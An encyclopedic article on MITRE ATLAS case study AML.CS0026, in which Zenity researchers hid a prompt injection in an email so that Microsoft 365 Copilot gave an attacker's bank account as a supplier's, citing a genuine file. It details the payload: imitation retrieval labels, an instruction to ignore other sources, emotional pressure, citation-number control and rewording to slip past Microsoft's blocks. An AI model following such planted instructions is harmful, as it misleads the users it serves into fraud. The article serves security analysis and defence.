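# MITRE ATLAS case study AML.CS0026: Microsoft 365 Copilot made to give an attacker's bank details

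## Microsoft 365 Copilot, prompt injection and the August 2024 talk

In August 2024, the security company Zenity presented a demonstration of an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant for office work. An outsider emailed an employee who used Copilot. When the employee asked Copilot for a supplier's bank details, it gave the outsider's account number and cited a genuine company file as its source.

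MITRE ATLAS, a public knowledge base of attacks on AI systems, lists the demonstration as case study AML.CS0026. MITRE (2023), the American non-profit that maintains ATLAS, modelled it on ATT&CK, its catalogue of conventional computer attacks. It draws the entries from real attacks and from realistic demonstrations by security teams. According to *Techniques from Zenity's GenAI Attacks Matrix Incorporated into MITRE ATLAS*, by Zenity's research arm, Zenity Labs, the attacker needed no access to any account inside the victim's organisation.

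### From a question to an answer

Microsoft 365 Copilot works inside Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. It uses a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce a plausible continuation of whatever text it receives. The model's training data contain nothing about a particular company's contracts or yesterday's meeting, so Copilot gives the model that material from the user's emails, files, chats and calendar. Law (2026), in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Passes 30 Million Paid Seats*, put the number of paid licences at more than 30 million in July 2026.

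The method is generally called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Software searches a store of documents and gives the results to a language model along with the user's question. Microsoft calls this step "grounding". Zenity Labs' *A Look Inside Microsoft Copilot's RAG System* uses the example of an employee who asks Copilot about the company's policy on vacation days.

Before passing the question to the model, Copilot searches the company's mail, documents and messages through an interface named Microsoft Graph. For users with a paid licence, Microsoft builds a semantic index, so the search covers meaning as well as exact words. Zenity Labs' *Inside Microsoft 365 Copilot* explains that software converts each text in such an index into a vector, a list of numbers that represents what the text is about. An employee who types "vacation" can therefore find a document headed "annual leave".

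According to Microsoft, Copilot searches only data that the user can already open, so an employee's question about vacation will not bring up a colleague's private file. This rule does not protect against a stranger's email. The email is in the employee's own mailbox, where the employee can open it, so Copilot may retrieve it.

Copilot then builds one long text. According to Zenity Labs, it starts with the system prompt (Microsoft's standing instructions to the model), followed by the employee's question and the contents of the files that the search found. The model continues this text with an answer. Copilot runs security, privacy and compliance checks on the result, sometimes with further searches. The employee then sees how many days the company grants, beside a link to the policy document.

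Such links are Copilot's citations, or references. They show the user what data an answer is based on and also make it more believable, as Zenity Labs' *Phantom References in Microsoft Copilot* points out. Microsoft advises users to review the sources and confirm critical details before acting on an answer, but a user in a hurry may take a familiar file name as enough confirmation.

Microsoft did not publish the exact layout of the assembled text, and in July 2024 Zenity's researchers tried to recover it from Copilot. They asked Copilot to summarise a file, which forced the file's contents into the prompt, and in the same message asked it to print the surrounding text in reverse. Most attempts produced gibberish, but after dozens of runs the output included the file's title, type and last modification time. A further prompt revealed the word "Snippet" directly before the file's contents.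 The same method worked on emails and Teams messages. Zenity Labs' *How Copilot Reads Your Emails and Teams Messages* reports that retrieved emails carry the sender's name and address, the time of receipt and a label for the type of item, and that messages from Teams, Microsoft's chat program, follow a similar pattern.

This reconstruction rests on a language model's output, which the researchers acknowledged might have been invented. But the file type and modification time in the output matched those of the real file, and the layout was similar for three kinds of material. Microsoft may have changed the format since. The attack relied on the labels being ordinary words and punctuation, which anyone can type into an email.

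### Direct and indirect prompt injection

A prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of the developer's or user's. The programmer Simon Willison proposed the term on 12 September 2022. The day before, Riley Goodside had posted an experiment with GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI. Goodside told the model to translate a text from English into French, but the text was an order to ignore those directions and output a taunt. GPT-3 output the taunt, even when Goodside added a warning that the text might contain tricks. In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, Willison (2022) considered this a security problem because developers were already building products by joining their own instructions to whatever a user typed.

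In a direct prompt injection, the attacker types instructions into the AI system. In an indirect one, the attacker has no access to the system and plants the instructions in material that it will later process for someone else. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter whose software uses a model to score job applications. A candidate may be able to manipulate the model by hiding a line in a CV that tells it to approve the CV for interview.

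The email with the false bank details was an indirect injection by this definition. The press article *How to Weaponize Microsoft Copilot for Cyberattackers* (Schwartz, 2024) presented the swapped account number as an example of direct injection, although the attacker in the demonstration sent an email and typed nothing into Copilot. Anyone who has an email address to write to can attempt an indirect injection, whereas a direct injection into a company's Copilot requires a login.

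Older software has a related weakness with a well-established fix. Many websites once built database commands by pasting a visitor's input into a line of SQL, the language programs use to query databases. A visitor who typed a fragment of SQL instead of a name could read or delete the whole database. Programmers now send the command and the input separately, so the database engine never interprets the input as a command.

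A language model has no such second channel. It receives the system prompt, the question and the retrieved documents as a single sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words) and computes which token is likely to come next. Nothing in that computation marks some tokens as instructions and others as data. Developers can label the retrieved documents, or train a model to give less weight to instructions inside them. Both measures make an attack harder, but the labels are tokens too, and training only makes the model less likely to follow those instructions. Willison hoped in 2022 for an equivalent of the database solution, but by April 2023 he thought it extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build with the models then available. David C largely agreed in December 2025, warning that it may never be possible to stop prompt injection as completely as SQL injection.

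David C prefers to compare the language model to a "confused deputy", the security term for a program that has more privileges than the attacker and uses them on the attacker's behalf. The comparison fits Copilot well because Copilot can search a company's files for an employee, and an email from a stranger who cannot search those files may influence what Copilot does with the results.

Planted instructions do not always succeed. A model can ignore an instruction in a document, and filters can catch it first. Michael Bargury, who led the Zenity work, told Schwartz that the team had found ten separate security mechanisms in Copilot, some scanning input and others output. An attacker has to find wording that gets past all of them. *ConfusedPilot* (2024), an academic paper by researchers outside Zenity from the same month as the talk, showed that malicious text in a retrieved document could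 still enter Copilot's prompt and corrupt its answer.

### The talk and its six demonstrations

Bargury was a senior security architect at Microsoft before he co-founded Zenity, where he is chief technology officer. On 8 August 2024 he gave a talk called "Living off Microsoft Copilot" at Black Hat USA, a large security conference in Las Vegas. The title plays on "living off the land", hackers' slang for attacks that use tools already present on the victim's systems. *Living off Microsoft Copilot* (Bargury, Sharbat and colleagues, 2024) lists four presenters, all from Zenity: Bargury, Tamir Ishay Sharbat, Gal Malka and Lana Salameh. Sharbat, a software engineer who worked on AI security, made the bank-details demonstration.

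Zenity sells security products for AI assistants, including Copilot, so it had a commercial interest in an alarming result. It also released its slides, videos and an attack tool called LOLCopilot, which let other people check its work.

Six demonstrations appear in Zenity's *Links and materials for Living off Microsoft Copilot*. Three of them need no compromised account:

- Sharbat made Copilot look up confidential information and leak it through a web search.
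- Sharbat made Copilot give false bank details while it kept the references to the original files.
- Malka made Copilot direct its user to a phishing site, a website that imitates a trusted one in order to steal passwords.

The other three are post-compromise attacks, which start after the attacker already controls an account or device in the organisation:

- Salameh automated spear phishing, the writing of deceptive emails tailored to each recipient, against everyone with whom the account's owner worked.
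- Salameh wrote one such email by hand with Copilot's help.
- Sharbat got around Microsoft's controls on sensitive documents and read their contents, in Zenity's words, "without leaving a trace".

Press reports counted five demonstrations. Lazzaro (2024), in *Microsoft's AI Copilot can be weaponized as an 'automated phishing machine'*, made the same distinction between attacks that begin inside a hijacked mailbox and those that begin with an email from outside. She added that all five were proofs of concept, not evidence that criminals were using Copilot in these ways.

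Bargury named the outside attacks "remote Copilot execution", after remote code execution, the class of flaw that lets an attacker run programs on someone else's computer. Zenity's *Living off Microsoft Copilot*, the slide deck for the talk, divides such an attack into a way in, a jailbreak (wording that overrides the model's standing instructions) and a way to cause harm. Email is the easiest way in. Teams is another, because its users can receive messages from other organisations, and according to the slides Copilot did not distinguish those from internal messages. The jailbreak works because retrieved results are "just another part of the prompt", as one slide puts it.

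The three outside demonstrations differ in the harm they cause and in what the victim has to do. In the data leak, an employee asked for a summary of recent emails, and an instruction in one of them made Copilot check the company's files for whether Microsoft's quarterly earnings had exceeded 53 billion dollars. Copilot then searched for one of two web pages, depending on the answer, and offered the employee a link to it. Willison noted in *Links and materials for Living off Microsoft Copilot* that the secret left the company only if the employee clicked. The phishing demonstration also depended on a click. The bank-details attack required neither a click nor a visit to a strange website, and the harm would come when the employee paid the account number on the screen.

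All three require the attacker to guess roughly what the user will ask, as the slides acknowledge. "Summarize my emails" is easy to guess, but a request for a particular supplier's bank details is harder. Still, a company that buys from a supplier will have to look up the account at some point.

### The fraud behind the demonstration

Diverting a company's payments is an old crime that investigators call business email compromise. Typically, a criminal takes over or imitates an executive's or supplier's email account and asks the finance department to send a payment to a new bank account. The message works because it appears to come from a familiar sender and concerns a payment that the staff expect to make.

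The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) lists 24,768 complaints of business email compromise in 2025, with losses of $3,046,598,558, an average of about $123,000 per complaint. Only investment fraud cost victims more, according to the FBI. In 2024 there were 21,442 complaints and $2.77 billion in losses, according to the American law firm Adams and Reese. CyberScoop reported that most of the money moved by wire transfer. These figures cover only what victims reported to the FBI, and they do not show how often an AI assistant was involved.

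An attacker who has hijacked a mailbox can also use its AI assistant to commit this fraud. Barracuda's *AI-enabled email accounts could become the ultimate insider threat* (2026) describes a controlled test in which an attacker moves from one employee's account to the chief executive's, then uses Copilot to help find a pending payment and draft the request that redirects it. IDM's *Attackers Weaponise Copilot in Controlled Test* puts the payment at $247,500. Finance staff in that scenario still receive a message asking them to change an account number, and many companies require a phone call to the supplier at that point.

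In Sharbat's demonstration, the employee started the exchange, nobody asked for a change of account, and Copilot gave the false account number in answer to a routine lookup. Phoning the supplier would still have exposed the fraud, but the employee had much less reason to call.

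## How one email changed the bank details in Copilot's answer

Sharbat's demonstration used an invented supplier, TechCorp Solutions. The researchers ran a series of smaller experiments, some of which failed, before they got Copilot to give a false account number for the company.

### Preparing the email

According to MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), the researchers found that Copilot indexed every email in an inbox, even if the recipient had not opened it, so an attacker only has to get a message delivered. The researchers already knew from their probing in July which labels Copilot puts around search results. MITRE adds that they also identified Copilot's citation notation and the name of its internal search function.

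Sharbat developed the text in stages, using shared files. The first version contained a false statement and no instructions. Zenity Labs' *RAG Poisoning* describes two fictional colleagues, Jane and Kris Smith. Jane shares a Word file with Kris that names Tamir Sharbat as the next chief executive of Microsoft. Kris, who has not noticed the file, asks Copilot who the next chief executive will be and gets Sharbat's name. This technique is called RAG poisoning because it gets attacker-written content into the store that an assistant searches. This version had an obvious flaw, because Copilot cited the file and the file showed Jane as its author.

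Sharbat then added instructions to a planted file, which made Copilot print ten emojis instead of a summary. A later version did the same when the user asked about katanas. But when Sharbat tried the method on Gamma Inc.'s bank details, Copilot ignored the planted text and gave the real details from an Excel file. Zenity Labs' *Indirect Prompt Injection* reports that a reworded version worked, although Microsoft's software blocked it "from time to time". Sharbat reworded it again to avoid the block.

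For the TechCorp attack, the researchers refined the instructions by trial and error on a separate instance of Copilot, then emailed the result to the victim. An attacker can easily rehearse this way, because anyone with a Copilot licence can make failed attempts in their own account, where the intended victim will not see them.

### The parts of the payload

The attacker hid the payload, the text planted for the model to read, in the email. Bargury showed the method to a reporter before the talk. TechTarget's *Zenity CTO on dangers of Microsoft Copilot prompt injections* (2024) describes a harmless-looking message with instructions in its underlying code, which a reader would find only by inspecting it. Copilot processed the hidden text along with the rest.

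The payload began with the question the employee was likely to ask. Copilot searches by meaning, so repeating the question made it more likely to find the email. A short passage then gave the attacker's account as TechCorp's, in the tone of an ordinary business record.

With only these two parts, Copilot would have had two conflicting account numbers to choose from, because the company's genuine file also matched the question. The failed Gamma Inc. test had shown that Copilot might well choose the genuine one, so the rest of the payload was meant to prevent that.

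Sharbat first disguised the false bank details as a false RAG entry, which is text inside one retrieved item that imitates a separate, genuine search result. Sharbat enclosed them in the same labels that Copilot put around retrieved content, so they looked like an excerpt from a real document. The imitation result also had its own ending, so the lines after it seemed to lie outside the retrieved material. Zenity Labs explains that this made Copilot more likely to treat those lines as instructions. SQL injection uses a similar trick when a visitor types the quotation mark that closes a data field.

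Sharbat wrote those next lines as if the employee were adding to the original request. They instructed the model to answer from this email alone and ignore all other sources. MITRE describes this as compromising Copilot's search function. That is a strong description, because the search had already run when the model read the instruction, which changed how the model used the results.

The researchers had earlier extracted Copilot's system prompt, which forbade content that would harm someone emotionally, so Sharbat also used emotional pressure in the payload by presenting disobedience as an insult to the user. Zenity did not report testing whether this part was necessary.

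The email's entire text reached the model as part of the prompt, probably with the sender's name and address. Even if it was included, the address was only more text in the prompt, and it did not stop the model from following a stranger's instructions.

### The source on the employee's screen

The final part of the payload controlled the citation, but accounts of it seem to conflict. Zenity says the demonstration changed the bank details "while keeping original file references for trustworthiness", and Zenity Labs later described a wrong answer that referred to "a reputable file". However, the payload that MITRE published contains an instruction to cite only the email.

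The way Copilot displayed its sources may explain this. Zenity Labs examined the traffic between Microsoft's servers and the Copilot client, the program on the user's screen, and found that the model cited a source by writing only a number in a special notation. The client then looked up the number in a list of the sources Copilot had processed and displayed the matching name and link. The model did not handle this list. Zenity described the reference information passed to the client as "just for show" on one of its slides.

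The payload specified the citation number as well as the source. The model could therefore answer from the email and write that number, while the client displayed a genuine file that had the same number in its list. This is an inference from how the citations worked, but it fits both accounts. It would also explain why Zenity's descriptions refer to original files although the answer came from an email.

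Citation manipulation means controlling which sources an assistant shows so that a false answer looks supported. Zenity Labs lists three variants: a wrong citation, an invented one, and a correct citation attached to wrong data. The TechCorp answer is an example of the third if the cited file was the one with the supplier's real bank details.

In Zenity Labs' tests, the notation could make Copilot cite sources it would otherwise have left out, but only sources already in its context. If the inference about numbering is right, a real attacker would also need a suitable file to have the right number in the victim's list. Otherwise, Copilot might show the employee an unrelated document or the attacker's email.

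### Email, Teams messages and shared documents

The TechCorp attack used an email, but it is easy to confuse with attacks that used documents because Zenity published its early experiments with shared files at about the same time.

Anyone could carry out the attack by email, whereas a malicious document was mainly useful to a colleague or someone with a guest account. Jane and Kris belonged to the same organisation, so Jane's file entered Kris's search results without Kris doing anything. A second post, Zenity Labs' *Indirect Prompt Injection*, points out that users have to accept files from unknown senders outside the organisation. They did not have to accept emails.

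Anyone outside the organization could also send its users Teams messages. Zenity Labs' *Copilot Vulnerable to RCE* (2024), which Bargury wrote the week after the talk, adds that Copilot could read these messages before the user accepted them. It also lists calendar invitations as a way for outsiders to reach Copilot. The TechCorp demonstration used neither Teams messages nor calendar invitations.

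### The claim of "remote Copilot execution"

Bargury compares the attack to remote code execution because in both, an outsider can feed data to an application, the application treats the data as instructions, and those instructions can do something harmful.

The comparison is useful for the first two elements. On the third, the bank-details attack was much more limited than ordinary code execution. Copilot could search and write an answer, but it did not make the payment, so the harm depended on a person believing the answer. Companies can also give Copilot plugins, which add functions such as sending emails or changing customer records. The TechCorp attack did not need plugins, but Bargury warned that an attacker could use them too.

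This dependence on the employee gave the attacker an advantage. The slides list security measures that restricted Copilot's web access to Microsoft's Bing search engine and kept links and images out of its answers. Such measures make it harder to smuggle out company data, but they do little against a false account number in plain text, because the attacker needs the company to send a payment, not data.

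Bargury also wrote that an attacker "needs no prior access or knowledge of your systems". This attack did not need prior access, and Zenity Labs (2025) repeated at the RSAC security conference that it required no compromised account. The claim about knowledge is true only in a narrow sense, because the attacker needs no technical details of the victim's network but has to know or guess that the company pays TechCorp. Bargury called the attack "surgical" because the attacker has to anticipate the user's question when writing the email.

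### What has to happen before money is lost

A thief who copied the demonstration would lose if any of these conditions failed:

- **The question is guessable.** The exact words are unnecessary, but the email has to name the right supplier, and an employee has to ask Copilot for the account instead of looking it up elsewhere.
- **Copilot retrieves the email and follows it.** The email competes with the company's own records, and Copilot's filters or the model itself may reject the instructions.
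- **The payload stays hidden.** An employee who sees odd instructions in a message may report it. This matters less if nobody opens the email.
- **The employee does not check.** Opening the cited file would reveal the discrepancy if that file contains the real account number. A phone call to the supplier would also reveal it.
- **The payment goes through.** The company's approval process or the bank may stop a transfer to an unfamiliar account.

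A loss can be no more likely than the least likely condition, and nobody measured these probabilities in the demonstration. But the attacker can send many emails at almost no cost, and each one can take effect whenever a search retrieves it. An email that nobody deletes may still be in the mailbox when the next invoice arrives.

### How much the demonstration proves

In a staged attack, Sharbat's text overrode an employee's request in a working product, Microsoft's own assistant, despite its defences. This is good evidence that the attack is possible. The Zenity slides give no success rate or number of attempts, and they describe no test on employees who did not know about the attack, so the demonstration is weak evidence of how often it would succeed.

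The blog posts contain a little more, including the failure with Gamma Inc. and the occasional blocks. Zenity Labs also reports that the final text worked "consistently", but gives no figures. That text was a shared file that made Copilot print emojis, so the claim does not directly cover an email with false bank details. Figures would have been especially useful because Zenity Labs had found during the July probing that Copilot's answers vary from one run to the next. Bargury also predicted, without giving data, that if Microsoft blocked the wording, finding a replacement would take minutes on average and hours at most.

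No money moved in the demonstration. Zenity Labs obscured this in a later summary of the case, writing that the victim "unknowingly transfers funds to the attacker's account". MITRE is more careful and describes financial harm only "if" the victim makes the transfer. Zenity's summary is best read as the scenario that the demonstration was meant to illustrate.

OECD's *Vulnerabilities in Microsoft Copilot Exposed at Black Hat USA* (2024), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, contains a similar mistake. It classifies the talk as an incident that caused "actual harms", although according to its own notes, the Wired and TechTarget articles reported no real harm. A count of attacks based on such entries would wrongly include a conference talk.

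Zenity also used the research to sell its products. Later in 2024, Zenity (2024) cited the Black Hat research when it announced a security product for Microsoft 365 Copilot. The product offered protection against "promptware", Bargury's term for content with hidden malicious instructions. His article had argued that companies needed new tools to detect it. Zenity's sales page, *Remote Copilot Execution*, says that hackers can "easily" poison Copilot's search results and take control of it. But Sharbat admitted at the end of the post on the experiments that a reliable injection "was not easy". The post is the better guide to the effort involved, although later attackers could start from the published method.

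Office 365 for IT Pros, a blog for administrators of Microsoft's office software, is sceptical of research by security vendors. Its post *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025) complains of too many "overhyped" reports that serve only to improve a company's reputation. But the post takes a later Zenity finding seriously because the Microsoft Security Response Center, which handles reports of security flaws, did so. In that case, an email made a customer-service agent built with Microsoft's tools send customer data to an attacker, and Microsoft fixed the problem in April 2025. The post notes that the 2024 attacks on Copilot used the same basic method.

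Microsoft's reaction is a sensible test because the company had little reason to exaggerate a flaw in its own product. Bargury wrote that the Response Center was "highly engaged" with the 2024 research and was working with Zenity on fixes, but this is Zenity's account of the exchange. *ConfusedPilot*, an independent study, found it "very easy" to change Copilot's answers by sharing a document that looked legitimate. Its experiments used documents inside a company, so they support the claim that retrieved text can mislead Copilot but do not test whether a stranger's email would.

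## How MITRE ATLAS recorded the case and how Microsoft responded

MITRE added the demonstration to ATLAS on 14 March 2025, seven months after the talk, under the title "Financial Transaction Hijacking with M365 Copilot as an Insider". The "insider" is Copilot, which could search the company's data on an employee's behalf.

### What an ATLAS case study contains

An ATLAS case study opens with a summary and fixed fields for the type of case, the actor, the target, the date and the references, followed by an ordered list of steps. Each step pairs a tactic (the attacker's aim at that point) with a technique (the method used to achieve it). All case studies use the same list of techniques, so a security team can look up other attacks that used a given method.

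A case study's type is either "exercise", a test by researchers, or "incident", an event involving real attackers or victims. An attack can count as an incident even if it fails. For example, MITRE gives that label to malware from 2025 that contained a prompt injection which did not work on the models researchers tried it on.

MITRE gives AML.CS0026 the type "exercise", with Zenity as the actor and Microsoft 365 Copilot as the target. The case is dated 8 August 2024, the day of the talk, and MITRE last modified the record on 7 November 2025. The record relies on Zenity's account and press coverage of it, and cites no independent repetition of the attack. Its references are an article in The Register, a social media post by Bargury and Zenity's video of the demonstration. The steps mention a "victim organization", so a reader who skips the type field could mistake the exercise for a real attack.

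### The fourteen steps

These are the steps under the names that ATLAS used in July 2026:

| Step | Tactic | Technique |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reconnaissance | Gather RAG-Indexed Targets |
| 2 | AI Model Access | AI-Enabled Product or Service |
| 3 | Discovery | Discover LLM System Information: Special Character Sets |
| 4 | Discovery | Discover LLM System Information: System Instruction Keywords |
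| 5 | Resource Development | Retrieval Content Crafting |
| 6 | Resource Development | LLM Prompt Crafting |
| 7 | Initial Access | Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application |
| 8 | Defense Evasion | LLM Prompt Obfuscation |
| 9 | Persistence | RAG Poisoning |
| 10 | Defense Evasion | False RAG Entry Injection |
| 11 | Execution | LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect |
| 12 | Privilege Escalation | AI Agent Tool Invocation |
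| 13 | Defense Evasion | LLM Trusted Output Components Manipulation: Citations |
| 14 | Impact | External Harms: Financial Harm |

The first six steps are preparation, and the attacker sends the email in step 7. The order is not strictly chronological, because an attacker would hide the payload (step 8) while writing the email.

Most of the tactics come from MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue, and some fit this case loosely. Persistence usually means keeping access to a system through restarts and password changes, often with hidden malware. MITRE applies it to the poisoned email because the instructions take effect whenever Copilot retrieves the message. The label makes practical sense because changing the employee's password would not stop the attack, and the company would have to find and delete the email.

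Privilege escalation means gaining permissions the attacker did not have before. An outsider cannot search the company's files, but the email influenced a program that can. However, the outsider received no company data and Copilot gained no new permissions, so "privilege escalation" only loosely describes an instruction to ignore some search results.

MITRE defines defense evasion as avoiding detection by AI-enabled security software. The false RAG entry fits this definition better than the hidden text and the manipulated citation, which were mainly meant to deceive the employee. According to MITRE, a false document inside a genuine item can get past data-monitoring tools and can't be deleted separately from that item.

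### What the case added to ATLAS

Many of the techniques in the table did not exist in ATLAS before this case. In October 2024, Zenity Labs launched the GenAI Attacks Matrix, an open-source list based on ATLAS. It then worked with MITRE to bring entries from that list into ATLAS. Zenity Labs counts eight new techniques and four new sub-techniques (narrower versions of a technique).

Its announcement names all eight techniques but only three of the four sub-techniques: Special Character Sets, System Instruction Keywords and Citation Manipulation. The fourth is probably System Prompt, which covers extracting a developer's standing instructions. MITRE created that entry on 12 March 2025, the same day as the others, but did not use it in the steps of this case.

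Nine of the fourteen steps use the new entries, which Zenity helped to write. Zenity also carried out the attack, so the close match between the attack and the catalogue does not independently confirm Zenity's analysis. The new entries are still useful to other researchers, because before March 2025 ATLAS had an entry for indirect prompt injection but none for a false search result inside an email.

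MITRE has since revised two of the steps. *AI Red Teaming Case Study* (Torkura, 2025) summarised the record as it stood in May 2025, when step 7 was "Exploit Public-Facing Application". That technique covers attacks that exploit a bug or design weakness in an internet-facing program, such as a web server. The countermeasures in Torkura's table were isolating applications, protecting them against exploits and managing privileged accounts. These would have done little against Sharbat's email, because the mail system was working normally when it delivered the message.

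On 29 October 2025, MITRE created a technique that fits better, *Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application*. It covers malicious prompts that an attacker places where an AI system will later read them. Its description lists email, shared document systems and service desks as possible routes. MITRE probably changed step 7 when it modified the case study nine days later.

Step 12 was originally called "LLM Plugin Compromise". MITRE renamed it "AI Agent Tool Invocation" in September 2025 (*Updates*, 2025), in a release that added several techniques for AI agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out tasks. The new name is more accurate for this case because the attacker did not break into a plugin.

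### The countermeasures in ATLAS

ATLAS also links techniques to mitigations. It recommends "Generative AI Guardrails", which are filters and checks around a model, for both RAG poisoning and false RAG entries. The guardrails should counter RAG poisoning by rejecting retrieved content that is untrusted, malicious, irrelevant or unsupported. To counter false RAG entries, they should validate each retrieved document and block any imitation entries inside it.

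The advice on false entries is easier to follow. An ordinary supplier has no reason to write Copilot's internal labels into an email, so software could search for those labels before the model reads the message. An attacker might change the wording slightly to avoid detection, but the imitation would then be less exact.

Rejecting "unsupported" content is harder. The sentence with the false bank details looked like a normal business record, so a filter could detect the wrong account number only by comparing it with a trusted source, such as the company's accounting system. A simpler rule would exclude all outside email from answers about bank accounts, but that would also exclude genuine messages from suppliers.

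ATLAS also recommends ways to hinder an attacker's preparation. It advises developers to filter out answers that reveal hidden labels or function names, which Zenity had obtained by questioning Copilot. It also recommends not publishing documentation about the data sources an assistant searches. That would have helped less here, because a researcher with a licence could test whether Copilot read unopened emails.

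Torkura's table from May 2025 has no mitigation for manipulated citations or financial harm. ATLAS recommends training users against phishing. For phishing with deepfakes (AI-generated imitations of real people), it advises confirming a request through an independent channel, such as a phone number already on file. MITRE does not link this training to manipulated citations, although the same phone call would expose a false account number in Copilot's answer.

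### The Slack AI and Copilot Studio cases

ATLAS has two similar case studies, both created on 7 November 2025. In AML.CS0035, the security company PromptArmor attacked Slack AI, the assistant in the workplace chat program Slack, by posting a malicious prompt in a public channel. An API key is a secret code that gives a program access to a service. When a user asked Slack AI about an API key in a private channel, the assistant retrieved both the key and the malicious prompt. The prompt's instructions were to display a false error message with a link that contained the key.

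This attack also depended on a user asking the right question, but the attacker wanted to take information out of the company, which required the victim to click the link. In the Copilot attack, the harmful information went from the attacker to the employee.

AML.CS0037 is Zenity's attack on a customer-service agent built with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for making custom assistants. The agent monitored an inbox and acted on messages as they arrived, so the attacker did not have to wait for an employee's question. Zenity built the agent itself, modelling it on one from the consulting firm McKinsey. MITRE notes that other prompts may still work despite Microsoft's fix for this attack, but mentions no fix in the Microsoft 365 Copilot record.

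### What the record leaves open

AML.CS0026 documents how one attack worked. It gives no success rate and cannot show how often criminals try the method. The number of similar records in ATLAS cannot show this either, because they are not a random sample of attacks. ATLAS had 33 case studies in September 2025, and its numbering had reached AML.CS0067 by July 2026. Some of that growth may have occurred because MITRE (2026) introduced new ways for outsiders to propose cases and techniques.

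Since September 2025, ATLAS has also rated the evidence for each technique. A technique is "feasible" if it has worked in a research setting, "demonstrated" if it has worked in a test on a realistic system, and "realized" if a real attacker has used it. In July 2026, RAG poisoning and false RAG entries were rated "demonstrated", and financial harm was rated "realized". The rating for financial harm applies to the technique across all cases, so it does not mean that anyone lost money through this attack.

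A "demonstrated" rating also does not expire, so a method that worked on Copilot in August 2024 keeps it even if Microsoft has since blocked the method.

### Microsoft's statement in 2024

Microsoft gave The Register a statement about Bargury's research at the time of the talk. PC Gamer's *Creating your own Microsoft Copilot chatbot is easy but making it safe* reproduces the statement. Microsoft thanked Bargury for reporting the techniques responsibly and said it was investigating the reports and continuously improving its systems to identify and reduce such threats.

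MITRE quotes the parts of Microsoft's response about the investigation and Microsoft's security products. It omits the thanks and a sentence in which Microsoft compares the methods with "other post-compromise techniques" and says they "require prior compromise of a system or social engineering".

That sentence is accurate for the three demonstrations that began with a compromised account. It fits the bank-details attack only if sending a deceptive email counts as social engineering, which normally means manipulating a person into doing something harmful. Sharbat's email manipulated Copilot, and the employee did not have to open it. ATLAS has a technique for phishing, which it defines as electronically delivered social engineering, but MITRE did not use it for this email.

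The method is not a post-compromise technique, even if it counts as social engineering in a broader sense. The attacker controlled no account or device in the company, and advice about protecting accounts would not have prevented the attack. Microsoft could reply that the attack still deceives a person, because the employee has to believe Copilot's answer. Zenity Labs also uses the term "social engineering attack" when it explains why an attacker would manipulate citations.

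*Security Researcher Demos Microsoft Copilot Flaws at Black Hat Conference* (2024) reports a similar comparison by Phillip Misner, Microsoft's head of AI incident detection and response, who said that misusing AI after a break-in carries much the same risks as other attacks from inside a compromised system. He recommended prevention and monitoring across a company's systems and user identities. Such monitoring can catch a thief who logs in to a stolen account and starts sending hundreds of emails, but in the bank-details attack, the only person using the account was its owner, who asked an ordinary question.

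Microsoft's statement also covered more than this attack. PC Gamer's article is mainly about Bargury's other Black Hat talk, on assistants made with Copilot Studio. After a warning from Zenity, Microsoft had already changed a setting in Copilot Studio so that new assistants no longer went online by default without requiring a login. That change did not protect assistants built earlier and was unrelated to false bank details.

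### Microsoft's defences against indirect prompt injection

Microsoft calls indirect prompt injection a "cross-prompt injection attack", or XPIA. In an article about attacks on the memory of AI assistants, Microsoft lists emails, documents and web pages as places where attackers can hide instructions, so it recognises the route that Sharbat used. It has several defences that apply at different points.

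A classifier, which is a program trained to recognise a category of input, can check for text that resembles an injection before the assistant's model acts on it. Microsoft offers developers one called Prompt Shields. A classifier can catch wording that its designers never saw, but it also makes mistakes, and an attacker can keep rewriting a payload until it passes. Sharbat did this in the Gamma Inc. experiment when Microsoft's software sometimes blocked the text.

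Microsoft also marks untrusted text so that the model can distinguish it from the user's request, a method it calls spotlighting. One version inserts a special character between the words of a retrieved document. This would weaken the false ending in the TechCorp payload, because the lines after it would also be marked. The model may still follow instructions in marked text, so the method lowers the risk without removing it.

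Other measures limit the damage after an injection succeeds. Microsoft blocks some routes by which data can leave, such as images whose web addresses contain stolen text, and it requires a user's confirmation before an assistant takes certain actions. Neither measure would have stopped Copilot from giving the false account number, because the attack did not depend on sending data out and Copilot took no action that required confirmation.

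Even if a model perfectly separated instructions from data and ignored every command in the email, it could still read the false account number as information and repeat it. The planted file about Microsoft's next chief executive had misled Copilot in this way without containing any instructions. To give the right bank details, an assistant also needs a way to decide which source to trust.

### Which reports Microsoft treats as vulnerabilities

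Microsoft does not treat every successful attack on an AI product as a vulnerability. One test is whether the attack crosses a security boundary, meaning a separation the product is supposed to enforce, such as the one between two users' private data.

Microsoft applied this test to an attack described in AML.CS0036, an ATLAS case study from Lumia Security. Lumia's researchers took login tokens from the memory of desktop AI programs, including Microsoft 365 Copilot, and used them to impersonate the user. The Microsoft Security Response Center replied that the attack did not bypass a security boundary and so did not qualify for a CVE, an entry in the public list of known software vulnerabilities. An attacker who can read a program's memory already has considerable control over the computer.

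By contrast, Microsoft assigned CVE-2026-24299 to a later set of Copilot flaws, some of which exposed data, and has since patched them, according to Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*.

The bank-details attack falls somewhere between these cases. Unlike Lumia's attacker, Sharbat's attacker started outside the company and changed the answer another person got from their assistant. But the attacker read none of the victim's data, so the result might count as a wrong answer under a strict test based on data access. The ATLAS record lists no CVE for the attack.

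### Whether Microsoft fixed the attack

The public accounts describe work on the problem but do not confirm a fix for this attack. MITRE last modified the case study 15 months after the talk, and the only response from Microsoft it included was still a statement that an investigation was under way. The lack of a confirmed fix does not show that the original email would still work, because companies often change filters without announcing it.

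Office 365 for IT Pros argued in July 2025 that the underlying problem remained. Microsoft could have blocked Sharbat's exact wording by then and still have left Copilot vulnerable to a different email. To confirm a fix for the underlying problem, someone would have to repeat the attack many times with new wording and report how often Copilot gave the false account number.

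## What later disclosures, experiments and field observations show

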